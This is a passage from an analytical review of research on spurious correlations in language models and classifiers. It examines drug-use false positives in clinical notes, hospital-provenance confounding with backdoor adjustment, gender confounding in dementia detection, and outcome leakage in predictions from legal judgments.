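The proofs assume that the training points are spread evenly over the sphere, that no two coincide, and that the kernel has limited smoothness and depends only on the difference between two points. The average answer must also vary smoothly enough for the kernel to represent it, so the setup leaves narrow transition zones between the regions. For the model that memorises and generalises, either the number of dimensions must grow with the dataset or the kernel must have a narrow spike added to it. The results carry over only to extremely wide neural networks.

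The theorem also covers only thresholds below 0.98. In the correlated regions, the model that memorises and generalises has a confidence of 1 on training points and about 0.98 on new ones, so a threshold of 0.99 would separate them if the training set were large enough. The mathematics therefore does not prove that the AUROC must fall. The evidence that it falls comes from experiments. In one of them, the team trained a small neural network on data of this kind, and its AUROC fell steadily as the correlated regions grew.

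The model in the proof also has a single output, which serves as both answer and confidence. A language model has thousands of internal values, and some could record whether a person is familiar even when the answer comes from the surname. The theorem doesn't rule this out. The poor results of the linear probes are evidence against it, but only for the small models and simple probes the team tried.

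### Later detectors

There appears to be no published replication of the surname experiment, but researchers have since proposed detectors for confident errors. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used a second model to measure how improbable the first model's answer was. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. For one pair of models on a set of trivia questions, however, it scored 0.69, below the 0.80 for the first model's entropy.

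A second model helps only if it does not make the same mistake. Two models trained on the same biographies would presumably both predict the city assigned to the surname. Gorbett and Jana did not test this case, but it is a risk in a specialised field where developers draw on the same few sources.

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a form of *cue removal*, deleting or masking a suspected cue to see whether the model's answer changes. In one question, the model had to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the All-Stars. It chose Clapton, although he had been associated with the All-Stars, probably because it linked the record label more strongly with him than with Stewart.

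The detector first removes the phrase that most affects the model's choice, then tests how the remaining phrases affect that choice. If the original answer was wrong, removing the misleading phrase often corrects it, but if the answer was right, the model tends to become uncertain. A classifier trained on examples of both patterns then classifies each new answer as right or wrong.

This detector reached an AUROC of 0.91 on questions about scientists when separate tests had shown that the model had learned the relevant facts. Semantic entropy, the method from 2024, scored 0.52 on the same questions. The new detector's score fell to 0.79 when the test included questions about facts the model had not learned. It may therefore help with errors like the one about Sarita Adve, if the model had learned the right answer. It is less promising for unfamiliar people with familiar surnames, because the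 model has learned no correct answer that removing the surname could recover.

An outside source worked better for missing knowledge. A program that checked the answers against the scientists' complete profiles scored 0.99 on the full set of questions about scientists, but this approach requires a reliable record of the facts.

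## Clinical notes and the detection of drug use

Clinical notes already contain spurious correlations like the one researchers planted in the surname experiment. A note often covers drinking, smoking and drug use in one short paragraph, and patients who do one of these things are more likely to do another. A language model may therefore treat a mention of alcohol as a sign of drug use, even when the note states that the patient takes no drugs.

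The link between drinking and drug use could help someone estimate how common drug use is in a city, but it is spurious when the task is to report what a note records about one patient. A model that wrongly infers drug use from drinking puts a false statement into that patient's data, which can expose the patient to stigma and affect how staff treat them.

### The Social History Annotation Corpus

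Much of the evidence comes from the Social History Annotation Corpus (SHAC). A social history is the part of a clinical note that describes how a patient lives, including work, housing and use of alcohol, tobacco and drugs. *Annotating Social Determinants of Health Using Active Learning* (Lybarger, Ostendorf and Yetisgen, 2020) introduced the corpus to train programs that extract these facts.

*The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health* (Lybarger, Yetisgen and Uzuner, 2023) reports that the released version has 4,405 social-history sections from two sources. Of these, 1,877 are from MIMIC-III, in the discharge summaries of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The other 2,528 are from University of Washington hospitals between 2008 and 2019. Ding's group, whose work on these notes is discussed in the first section, describes the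 Washington patients as chronic pain patients. Lybarger and colleagues instead list a pool of 118,000 notes, 83,000 of them from emergency departments.

Annotators marked every mention of alcohol, drugs, tobacco, employment and living situation. They also recorded whether the use of each substance was current, past or absent.

Risk factors such as drug use and homelessness are fairly rare in notes, and annotation is expensive. A program therefore chose 71 per cent of SHAC's training sections, favouring those that differed from the rest and those that a simple classifier found hard to label. This raised the share of sections with risk factors, including patients' use of more than one substance. The test sections were a random sample. Alcohol, tobacco and drug use may therefore be more strongly linked in the training sections than in ordinary notes.

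### Drinking and smoking as cues

Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, tested several language models on the MIMIC part of SHAC. Each model first had to find any words in a note that referred to drug use, then classify the use as current, past or none. An answer of "current" or "past" counted as a false positive if the annotators had recorded no drug use or an unknown status for that note.

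The main model was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, it wrongly detected drug use in 66.21 per cent of the drug-negative notes that recorded drinking, compared with 28.83 per cent of those that did not. For smoking, the figures were 61.11 and 29.76 per cent.

Many patients both drink and smoke, so these comparisons overlap. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of notes (96 of 145 and 64 of 222 for drinking, for instance), and Sakib and colleagues also give rates for notes that record both habits. That is enough to calculate the false positive rate for four separate groups:

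| Model and prompt | Neither habit (146 notes) | Smoking only (76) | Drinking only (59) | Both (86) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, no examples | 19% | 47% | 56% | 73% |
| Llama 70B, three examples | 8% | 20% | 44% | 51% |
| Llama 70B, step-by-step reasoning | 2% | 16% | 32% | 35% |
| Llama 8B, before fine-tuning | 23% | 66% | 61% | 81% |
| Llama 8B, after fine-tuning | 2% | 32% | 20% | 41% |
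| Med42 70B, three examples | 6% | 36% | 53% | 77% |
| Qwen 72B, three examples | 46% | 49% | 71% | 57% |

The Llama models made more errors on notes for patients with either habit alone than for patients with neither. Qwen wrongly found drug use in about half of all the notes, and its error rate was 53 per cent for both smokers and non-smokers. The lack of a gap between the two groups therefore does not show that Qwen read the notes more carefully.

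When given no examples, the 70B model wrongly flagged drug use in 44 per cent of the 367 drug-negative notes. That error rate would make it nearly useless for finding drug users. About 20 per cent of the MIMIC sections in SHAC record drug abuse, so out of 1,000 sections the model would wrongly flag about 350 and correctly flag at most 198. Even if it missed no cases, nearly two thirds of the flagged sections would contain no record of drug use.

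Sakib and colleagues suggest that the errors come from associations learned in pretraining. The model had not been fine-tuned on SHAC, so the cause lies in its earlier training or in the prompt. But the model may have misapplied SHAC's categories rather than inferred drug use from drinking. Alcohol and nicotine are drugs in the ordinary medical sense, although SHAC puts them in categories separate from "Drug". With no examples and only a request to extract "Drug" text, the model might have marked "alcohol" as the drug and then correctly reported that the patient currently used it. The published results don't show which explanation is correct.

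### Removing the cues

To test whether mentions of alcohol and smoking caused the errors, Sakib and colleagues removed the mentions of one substance at a time. In notes that recorded drinking, removing the alcohol mentions lowered the 70B model's false positive rate from 66.21 to 55.17 per cent. The researchers took this as confirmation that the mentions drive the predictions.

Alcohol mentions have a limited effect on the rate. Before their removal, the rate in drinking notes was 37.4 points higher than in other notes. Removing them lowered the rate in drinking notes by 11 points. It also lowered the rate in other notes from 28.83 to 25.23 per cent, since those notes can contain phrases such as "denies alcohol". The gap therefore shrank by only a fifth, to 29.9 points.

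The result was even weaker for smoking. Removing the smoking mentions lowered the rate from 61.11 to 56.79 per cent in smokers' notes and from 29.76 to 26.34 per cent in the other notes, so the gap between them barely changed.

The other set-ups give somewhat more support to the claim about alcohol. Removal reduced the alcohol gap by 39 per cent when the 70B model had three examples, by 27 per cent in both Med42 and the fine-tuned 8B model, and by 58 per cent in Qwen, where the gap was already small.

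Smoking does not explain the rest of the alcohol gap. When the alcohol mentions were removed, the 70B model's rate without examples fell from 56 to 41 per cent among patients who drank but did not smoke, and from 19 to 16 per cent among patients who did neither. About two thirds of the gap between these groups remained, though neither group smoked.

The remaining gap could exist because notes that record drinking may discuss substance use at greater length, or contain vaguer statements that could refer to drugs. The deletion could also have created new errors. In an example that Sakib and colleagues made up to illustrate the task, the annotated mention in "Patient occasionally uses alcohol" is the single word "alcohol". If the team deleted only such words, the remaining text would be "Patient occasionally uses", which looks more like a reference to drugs than the original did.

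Deletion may have done harm, because removing alcohol mentions raised the 70B model's error rate in notes without recorded drinking from 12 to 16 per cent when the model had three examples. Replacing "alcohol" with a harmless word, such as "coffee", would have been a cleaner test because it leaves the sentence intact.

### Examples, warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Sakib and colleagues then tried to reduce the errors by changing the prompt. Some prompts included three solved cases, chosen to cover different combinations of substances and both outcomes, and others included up to eight. Another version warned the model never to assume that one behaviour implies another and to extract only what the note stated. The step-by-step prompt told the model to find the relevant information, consider the examples and explain its reasoning before answering. The false positive rates for the 70B model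 were:

| Prompt | Drinking recorded | No drinking recorded | Gap in points | Smoking recorded | No smoking recorded | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 66% | 29% | 37 | 61% | 30% | 31 |
| Three examples | 48% | 12% | 37 | 36% | 18% | 18 |
| Up to eight examples | 46% | 11% | 35 | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| Warnings | 41% | 5% | 35 | 30% | 11% | 18 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 34% | 7% | 27 | 26% | 11% | 15 |

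Every prompt made the model less likely to report drug use wrongly, but only step-by-step reasoning substantially reduced the difference between drinkers and other patients. Warning the model directly about the suspected error lowered the error rates for both groups by similar amounts, so the alcohol gap stayed almost unchanged. The warnings seem to have made the model more cautious about reporting drug use in general, without making it much less sensitive to alcohol. Every prompt reduced the smoking gap more than the alcohol gap.

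The benefit of reasoning is also smaller than the paper's comparison suggests, at about 14 percentage points rather than 32. The paper compares the 34 per cent rate for step-by-step reasoning with the 66 per cent rate for a prompt without examples. But the step-by-step prompt was built on the one with three examples, which had already lowered the rate to 48 per cent.

A model can also achieve a low false positive rate by missing real cases. A model that answered "none" to every note would have a false positive rate of zero but would find no drug users. Sakib and colleagues chose the measure for the good reason that a false report of drug use can harm a patient. But without recall, readers can't tell whether a prompt helped the model to read the notes or only made it less likely to answer "current" or "past".

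A later study shows the risk of judging a prompt by one kind of error. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 whether hospital discharge summaries showed that patients had particular diseases, testing 16 diseases in all. Step-by-step prompting corrected 35.7 per cent of the model's errors but made 47.5 per cent of its correct answers wrong. Because the model had started with far more correct answers than errors, the prompt introduced far more errors than it corrected.

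Two milder prompts, which told the model to rely on clinical findings or to be objective, corrected 13 and 21 per cent of the errors. They spoiled only 3 to 4 per cent of the correct answers, but even that was enough to outweigh the corrections. (The paper's own remedy, which steers the model's answers from inside, belongs with the methods in a later section.)

These results don't contradict those for drug use, since the model was much smaller and the task was different. Any new response that didn't match a permitted answer also counted as wrong, so the format of the answers may explain some of the harm from reasoning. The results still show that a prompt that helps one model with one clinical question may not be safe for another.

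### Fine-tuning and medical training

Fine-tuning on the MIMIC part of SHAC greatly reduced the 8B model's errors. Sakib and colleagues conclude that such training helps to override biases from pretraining. For smoking, the evidence depends on how one measures the bias:

| Llama 8B | Smoking recorded | No smoking recorded | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74.07% | 33.66% | 40 points | 2.2 |
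| After fine-tuning | 36.42% | 7.32% | 29 points | 5.0 |

The difference in points, which measures how many extra false reports smokers receive, fell from 40 to 29 per 100 patients. This is a real benefit to them. But the ratio, which measures how unevenly the errors fall on the two groups, more than doubled. Before fine-tuning, a smoker without recorded drug use was about twice as likely as a non-smoker to receive a false report. Afterwards, the smoker was five times as likely.

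The ratio for alcohol also rose, from 2.0 to 2.7, while the difference fell from 36 to 20 points. Fine-tuning cut the number of false positives from 189 to 74. The model still made them often in notes that recorded drinking, smoking or both, which accounted for all but 3 of the 74.

This is roughly what one would expect if the fine-tuning data contained the same correlation. Smokers' notes in the training data are more likely to record drug use, so training gives the model no reason to ignore smoking when the rest of the note is ambiguous. The program that chose SHAC's training sections favoured patients who used several substances, which may have strengthened the link. Sakib and colleagues did not test this, which would require a comparison with a model fine-tuned on notes in which smoking and drug use were unrelated.

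General medical training did not solve the problem either. Given a prompt with three examples, Med42, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with extra medical training, wrongly found drug use in 66.90 per cent of notes that recorded drinking and 57.41 per cent of notes that recorded smoking. The general Llama model, given the same kind of prompt, made this error in 48.28 and 36.42 per cent. In notes without recorded drinking, the error rates were much closer, at 16 per cent for Med42 and 12 per cent for the general model, so Med42's additional errors were mostly in notes that contained a cue such as drinking.

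Med42's medical training may have strengthened the association between substances, since medical text often discusses them together. But Med42 was built on Llama 3 and the general model was Llama 3.1, so the difference between them might also come from the base model. Warnings lowered Med42's false-positive rate in notes that recorded drinking only from 67 to 63 per cent, while step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 48 per cent.

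### Differences between men and women

The error rates also differed by gender. Without examples, the 70B model wrongly found drug use in 71.15 per cent of the notes about men who drank and 53.66 per cent of those about women who drank. For smokers, the figures were 66.67 and 50.88 per cent. In notes without recorded drinking, the rates were almost the same, at 28 per cent for men and 29 per cent for women. The gap among drinkers remained when the 70B model had three examples, and it was about 15 percentage points for the fine-tuned 8B model.

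Sakib and colleagues interpret the 17.5-point gap between men and women as a second spurious correlation that compounds the first. The evidence is thin, because only 41 of the 145 drinking notes were about women, and with so few notes a gap of that size is near the edge of what chance could produce. In Qwen the gap was reversed, with 68 per cent for women and 61 per cent for men. The comparison is also between different notes, and doctors may describe men's and women's drinking differently.

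A better test changes only the patient's stated gender. The 2026 study did this for 16 diseases, giving the 8B model each discharge summary twice, once with each gender in the prompt. Gender should have made no difference, but the answer changed in between 9.7 and 53.5 per cent of cases, depending on the disease, and most often for high blood pressure. This is strong evidence that a small model can rely on gender in clinical text. The study did not run the same test on SHAC, so it does not establish that gender affected the answers about drug use.

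### A newer model on the same notes

Models that reason before they answer do much better on SHAC, although nobody appears to have repeated the alcohol and smoking test with them. In *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes*, Dogan, Yu and Peng (2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini the corpus's full annotation guidelines and 50 solved examples, ran it three times on each note, and kept the majority answer. The model had to extract every detail about all five subjects, including how much a patient drank and when a smoker had quit.

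The model's F1 score was 0.866 over notes from both sources, compared with 0.889 for the best of the specially trained systems in a 2022 competition. It did worst on drug use, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.74, against 0.92 and 0.89 for alcohol. It therefore missed information about drug use more often than it invented it. One cannot calculate a false positive rate from these scores, because they also cover details such as the type of drug and treat correctly extracted denials as correct answers.

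Dogan and colleagues also checked 100 of the model's outputs by hand. Of the 78 apparent errors, 23 were faults in the annotations or scoring, such as a correct detail the annotators had left out. If the annotations for drug use have similar omissions, some of the false positives in the 2025 study may have been correct answers. But such omissions are unlikely to explain why drinkers had more than twice the error rate of other patients, unless annotators made far more mistakes in drinkers' notes.

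The guidelines probably helped o4-mini, because they explain which substances belong in which category. The smaller Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, could not use such a long prompt as well. It scored only 0.591, and one of its typical mistakes was extracting facts from the solved examples instead of the patient's note.

### Confounding by provenance

Drinking and smoking are cues within a single note. Another cue, described in the first section, is wording that reveals which hospital a note came from. Ding and colleagues call this problem *confounding by provenance*. It arises in SHAC because the rates of drug abuse differ, at 41.1 per cent for Washington and 19.8 per cent for MIMIC, a gap that they attribute to sampling.

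The program that looked for risk factors explains only part of the 21-point difference. It chose 79 per cent of the Washington training sections and, based on Lybarger and colleagues' totals, about 60 per cent of the MIMIC ones, which is 55 and 42 per cent of all the sections from each source. If the chosen sections had the same rate of drug abuse in both sources, and the random ones did too, the program could account for at most about 12 of the 21 points. The choice of patients and types of note probably also mattered, since people in an emergency department differ from people leaving intensive care.

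The effect on a model's predictions follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that an ambiguous sentence, perhaps about missed appointments, is 1.5 times as common in notes that record drug abuse as in notes that do not. This figure is the sentence's *likelihood ratio*. To find the probability of drug abuse given the sentence, one multiplies the odds at that source by 1.5:

Washington: 0.411/0.589 × 1.5 = 1.05, which is a probability of 51 per cent

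MIMIC: 0.198/0.802 × 1.5 = 0.37, which is a probability of 27 per cent.

A program that flags every note with a probability above 50 per cent would flag a Washington note containing the sentence but not a MIMIC note containing it. Both probabilities are correct as long as the rate of drug abuse in each source stays the same. If Washington's rate fell to 15 per cent, as in the first section's example, the correct probability there would be 21 per cent, but a model that recognises Washington's style would still give 51 per cent.

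### Backdoor adjustment

*Backdoor adjustment* is a method from the study of cause and effect that removes the influence of a known confounder. Ding and colleagues applied a version that other researchers had adapted for text. If x is the text of a note, y is drug abuse and z is the source, the adjusted probability is

P(y|x) = Σz P(y|x, z) P(z),

where Σz means a sum over the sources.

An ordinary model in effect uses P(z|x) instead of P(z), as in the formula in the first section. For every note, the adjusted version weights each source by its share of the training data, so the style of a note no longer matters.

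In practice, the team trained a logistic regression on the text together with a label for the source. To classify a new note, the program calculates the probability of drug abuse twice, once as if the note came from Washington and once as if it came from MIMIC, then takes the weighted average. Washington supplied 57 per cent of the SHAC sections, so the ambiguous sentence gets

0.57 × 51 + 0.43 × 27 = 41 per cent,

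wherever it appears. Whether this is an improvement depends on how Washington's rate changes after training. For the sentence in a Washington note, the probabilities would be:

| Washington's new rate of drug abuse | Correct probability | Ordinary model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 21% | 51% | 41% |
| 41% (no change) | 51% | 51% | 41% |
| 60% | 69% | 51% | 41% |

The adjusted model's estimate is closer to the truth than the unadjusted model's when the two sources become more alike, though it is still far too high in this case. It is further from the truth when the difference between the sources stays the same or grows, because the adjustment removed a cue that was still useful.

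Ding and colleagues drew training sets of 2,000 notes in which drug abuse appeared in 50 per cent of the Washington notes and 20 per cent of the MIMIC notes. They varied the ratio between the two rates in test sets of 500 notes, while keeping the overall rate and each source's share of the notes fixed. They scored models by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision over all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect model.

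Adjustment raised the AUPRC when drug abuse became much more common in the MIMIC notes relative to the Washington ones. The gain was 0.02 to 0.04 for a model that recorded only which words a note contained, and 0.04 to 0.06 for a model that used Sentence-BERT, a small language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. When drug abuse instead became even more concentrated in the Washington notes, adjustment lowered the AUPRC by 0.01 to 0.02.

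The gains were larger than the losses, so adjustment is a reasonable precaution for a hospital that can't predict how its patients will change, provided it has the source of every training note. AUPRC depends only on how a model ranks the notes, so these scores don't measure how accurate its probabilities were, which would matter to a hospital that flags notes above a fixed threshold.

The adjustment was still needed with a larger language model. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, repeated the experiment with text representations from Llama 2. They measured how steeply the AUPRC changed as the ratio between the sources changed. In one setting, the slope was 0.028 for Sentence-BERT, 0.016 for the simple list of words and 0.013 for Llama 2. Llama 2 was much more stable than Sentence-BERT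 but only slightly more stable than the word list, which ignores word order and meaning.

Adjustment made Llama 2 only slightly more stable. The team averaged the model's internal values over each text and trained a logistic regression on those averages, without fine-tuning the model or asking it to read the notes. The findings may therefore not apply to a model that answers questions about a note directly.

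### Masking weights in dementia detection

Backdoor adjustment changes how a program calculates its predictions but does not change the language model. Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, tried to remove a confounder, the speaker's gender, from the weights of a model that detects dementia from speech transcripts. Men and women may describe the same thing in different words, so if dementia is more common in one gender in the training data, a model can learn that gender's wording as a sign of the disease.

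One set of transcripts came from 290 people describing a picture, and the other from interviews with 70 people. To make the problem severe, the team resampled the data so that the link between gender and dementia in training was reversed in testing. In one setting, the rate of dementia among women in the training data was a fifth of the rate among men. With equal numbers of men and women, and dementia in half of all cases, that works out to 17 per cent of the women and 83 per cent of the men. The test data reversed these figures.

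The simpler of the team's two methods, the Dual Filter, works as follows:

1. Start with two identical copies of BERT. Fine-tune one to detect dementia and the other to identify the speaker's gender.
2. In each copy, list the weights that changed most during fine-tuning.
3. Compare the lists, and choose the weights that appear in both, those that appear only in the gender list, or the whole gender list.
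4. Set the chosen weights to zero in the copy that detects dementia.

The other method trains a single model on dementia and then on gender, and allows more of its layers to change at each stage. It then masks the weights that responded most to gender in each of those layers. An earlier method masked only the final layer, which was not enough to remove the bias. This suggests that information about gender had spread through the network.

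In the setting described above, the original model's false positive rate differed by 23 percentage points between healthy men and healthy women. When the team used the weights that appeared in both lists and masked 10 per cent, the difference fell to 3 points, while the AUPRC fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. Masking everything in the gender list harmed dementia detection more, probably because some of those weights also helped detect dementia.

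The result is promising, but it is one of the better trade-offs among the many masking levels the team tried. A developer would have to choose the level before seeing the test results. The best method also differed between the two sets of transcripts. Resampling such small collections produced many duplicates, which Sheng and colleagues acknowledge may weaken the findings.

Balancing the data might not have been enough. When the team trained BERT on data with equal numbers in every combination of gender and diagnosis, its AUPRC still differed between men and women by 0.07 on the picture descriptions and 0.10 on the interviews. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to confounding by gender. Dementia may also be easier to detect in one gender's speech, in which case removing information about gender would not close the gap.

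The same procedure could in principle remove information about which hospital a note came from, if one trained the second copy to recognise the hospital instead of the speaker's gender. The team did not test this, and it is unclear whether a method designed for BERT, which has about 110 million weights, would work on models thousands of times larger.

### Moving a model between hospitals

Performance can drop between real hospitals even without artificial resampling. In the 2022 competition that used SHAC, the best system had an F1 score of 0.901 when it was trained and tested on MIMIC notes. When its SHAC training data came only from MIMIC, it scored 0.774 on Washington notes, compared with 0.889 when it was trained on both sources.

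These figures exaggerate the benefit of adding Washington's data. The 0.774 came from testing on the Washington training and development sections, where the selection program had picked most of the notes because they were unusual or hard to label. The 0.889 came from testing on a random sample. Some of the difference therefore reflects harder notes, and some of the rest may come from unfamiliar abbreviations and phrasing rather than a spurious cue.

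*Large Language Models for Social Determinants of Health Information Extraction* (Keloth, Selek and colleagues, 2024), a broader study, found the same difficulty with a larger language model. The researchers collected notes from four American institutions, including a psychiatric hospital and the Mayo Clinic, and labelled 21 social factors in them. How staff recorded these factors and how often the factors appeared both varied substantially between hospitals, types of note and groups of patients. These two kinds of variation are the conditions for confounding by provenance.

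A fine-tuned Llama model had an F1 score above 0.9 for identifying which factors a note mentioned when its training and test notes came from the same collection, but it did less well on collections it had not trained on. Keloth and colleagues also trained models on all four collections together, which gives a model more varied wording but also allows it to learn each hospital's typical rates. Checking whether a model had learned them would require changing those rates in the test data, as Ding's group did with SHAC. No such test appears to have been published for the reasoning models that hospitals could use today.

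## Tribunal judgments and the prediction of outcomes

Researchers have trained many models to predict who will win a legal case, a task called *legal judgment prediction*. They mainly hope to help people decide, before a court rules, whether to sue, settle or give up. However, most of the training data comes from published judgments, which judges write after deciding the case. The wording of a judgment can therefore reveal the outcome the model is meant to predict, a problem called outcome leakage.

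### Why a judgment is a poor basis for a forecast

Suppose an employee claims unfair dismissal. Her employer alleges that she was late twenty times, and she says it was only twice. Anyone forecasting the outcome before the hearing has two conflicting accounts. The judgment may state as fact that she was late twice, and it may omit facts that did not affect the result. Its statement of facts therefore reflects the decision, even with the verdict and reasoning deleted. Phrases such as "not accepted" or "failed to establish" also indicate who won.

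Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, distinguish forecasting, which uses documents from before the decision, from classifying, which uses documents from after it. They compared the two at the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states. When the Court asks a government to respond to a complaint, it publishes a summary of the applicant's account and a list of questions, often years before it rules. The team trained models to predict whether the Court would find a violation, using either these early summaries or the facts sections of the later judgments. Both tests used the same cases.

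The scores below are *macro-F1* scores. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each possible outcome, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. The first model counts phrases of one to five words. The other two are based on Legal-BERT, a version of BERT pretrained on legal text.

| Model | 2018, judgment | 2018, early summary | 2019, judgment | 2019, early summary | 2020, judgment | 2020, early summary |
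|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Hierarchical BERT | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Legal-BERT | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

For cases decided in 2018 and 2019, every model predicted outcomes much better from the judgments than from the early summaries, and the results for 2016 and 2017 were similar. The two language models clearly outperformed the phrase counts in those years only when they had the judgments. With the early summaries, the hierarchical BERT scored about the same as the phrase counts, and Legal-BERT scored somewhat lower. For cases decided in 2020, the judgments no longer gave an advantage, and Medvedeva and colleagues could not explain why.

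The judgments' facts sections were slightly longer than the summaries, but shortening them to match made little difference to the phrase-counting model. Its 100 most heavily weighted phrases averaged 2.5 words for judgments and 1.4 for early summaries, perhaps because judgments contain stock phrases that go with one result.

Leakage may not account for the whole gap, because the early summaries contain only the applicant's side, while the judgments also cover the government's. A forecaster with both sides' arguments might therefore do better than these scores suggest. The "no violation" group also included complaints that the Court had rejected as inadmissible on their merits. If the facts of those cases came from a different type of document, its format would have been another cue to the outcome.

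### The Employment Tribunal claims

Documents written before a decision are often unavailable. At the UK Employment Tribunal, for example, researchers can read many judgments but have little access to the claim forms and employers' responses. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, therefore studied how much leakage affects models trained on material from the tribunal's judgments. Their data covered 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. One judgment may decide several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages.

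Instead of the full judgment, the models received a short description of each claim, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts that averaged 81 tokens. Language models had extracted both from the judgment, and the instructions for the summaries were designed to exclude the result. Even so, at least one of two human readers found that the text revealed the outcome in 289 of the 1,128 test claims, or 25.6 per cent.

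The models had to choose between three outcomes:

| Label | Share of claims | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 39.5% | Success on the merits or for procedural reasons |
| Loss | 48.8% | Failed, dismissed, struck-out, withdrawn and settled claims |
| Other | 11.7% | No final result yet, such as a request for more evidence |

Counting settlements as losses is questionable, because an employer may pay a claimant to settle. A prediction of "Loss" therefore does not necessarily mean the claim is weak. The language model DeepSeek extracted the labels for the 32,030 training claims from the judgments, and a human expert labelled the test claims.

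With these shares, a model that always predicted "Loss" would be right 48.8 per cent of the time. Its F1 score would be 0.66 for "Loss" and zero for the other two labels, giving a macro-F1 of 0.22. The small "Other" group strongly affects macro-F1. A model that got every win and loss right but never predicted "Other" would be right 88 per cent of the time and still have a macro-F1 of about 0.63.

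Watson and colleagues trained simple classifiers on counts of words or phrases, and another on numbers that a small language model produced from the text. They also asked DeepSeek and PhD students who specialised in employment law to predict the outcomes. The classifiers, DeepSeek and the students all had the same inputs.

| Predictor | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Best trained classifier | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek, five examples | 0.54 |
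| Law PhD students | about 0.51 |
| DeepSeek, no examples | 0.47 |

Watson's group states that all the models beat the students, but DeepSeek did not beat them when it was given no examples. The best classifier could learn from 32,030 labelled claims how often each kind of claim succeeds, fails or remains undecided, and which phrases accompany each result. Its lead over the students therefore does not show that it understood the law better.

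All but one of the standard classifiers scored higher on the claims with leaks than on the rest. The exception, a model that counted single words, did about equally well on both. Watson and colleagues suggest that the outcome of the claim is usually revealed by a phrase, such as "was unfairly dismissed", which a single-word model cannot recognise. This model's similar scores also count against the idea that the claims with leaks were simply easier, because it should then have done better on them too.

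### Three tests with the leaked phrases

The best classifier used only three-word phrases, the 5,000 most common ones in the data. DeepSeek sorted these phrases and marked 200 of them, or 4 per cent, as revealing a result either openly or by implication. The list included "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend". Watson and colleagues then ran three experiments with it, reporting macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100:

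| Classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Original, with all 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Trained on the 200 listed phrases alone | 56.07 |
| Original, with the 200 phrases masked in the test claims | 60.85 |
| Retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.62 |

The 200 phrases are enough for a fairly high score, yet the original model loses little without them. Both can be true because several phrases in a summary may carry the same information. The losses are also small, so chance could explain much of them. If accuracy fell by the same number of points as macro-F1, the model would predict about 16 fewer of the 1,128 claims correctly with the phrases masked at test time, and about 7 fewer if retrained without them.

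Watson and colleagues conclude that a model can still learn genuine legal signals once the shortcuts are removed. They may be right, but the retrained model could also have used leaks that were not on the list. For instance, "the claimant failed to establish" contains three overlapping three-word phrases, and a list that includes one may miss the others. If 5 per cent of the 4,800 unlisted phrases revealed a result, there would be 240 of them, more than the whole list. The score of 61.62 also covers all the test claims, including the 289 with leaks, so the retrained model's score on the other claims would be better evidence.

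The list is unreliable. A law professor and a law PhD candidate each judged whether the phrases in the same sample of 30 were leaks, without seeing DeepSeek's answers. They agreed with each other on 73 per cent of the phrases, while DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67 per cent and with the professor on 53 per cent. DeepSeek had marked 20 of the 30 as leaks, so a reviewer who called every phrase a leak would also have agreed with DeepSeek on 67 per cent.

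Some of the listed phrases may not be leaks. "Unauthorised deduction from" had a large weight in favour of "Win", but "unauthorised deduction from wages" is a type of claim, known from the day the employee files it. If such claims succeed more often than others, the phrase is a legitimate basis for a forecast. Similarly, "claimant failed to" could introduce a finding by the tribunal or an undisputed fact, such as a failure to turn up for work.

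By a rough calculation, the phrases probably also help the model with many claims in which the readers saw no leak. Suppose that the 200 phrases appeared only in the claims the readers marked and always identified the right outcome, and that the model answered "Loss" for everything else. If the marked claims had the usual mix of outcomes, the model's macro-F1 would be about 51, but the real model scored 56. Some of the phrases may leak the outcome subtly, since the readers' instructions emphasised outcomes that the text stated explicitly. Others may give ordinary information about the claim. Training a model on 200 equally common phrases that were not on the list would have helped to show how much of the score came from leakage.

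The three experiments concern only the phrase-counting classifier, so they do not show how far DeepSeek relied on the same wording when it predicted outcomes from a prompt. DeepSeek had not trained on the 32,030 labelled claims, so it had less chance to learn which stock phrases accompany a win, but it could presumably recognise a plain statement of the result.

### Legal-BERT and irrelevant words

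Legal text can also contain spurious cues unrelated to leakage. In *Knowledge is Power*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Legal-BERT to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated. In one case, removing a single opening square bracket changed the prediction from no violation to violations of five articles. In another, the model had predicted a violation of only Article 3, the ban on torture and degrading treatment, but removing the word "the" made it add a violation of Article 5, the right to liberty.

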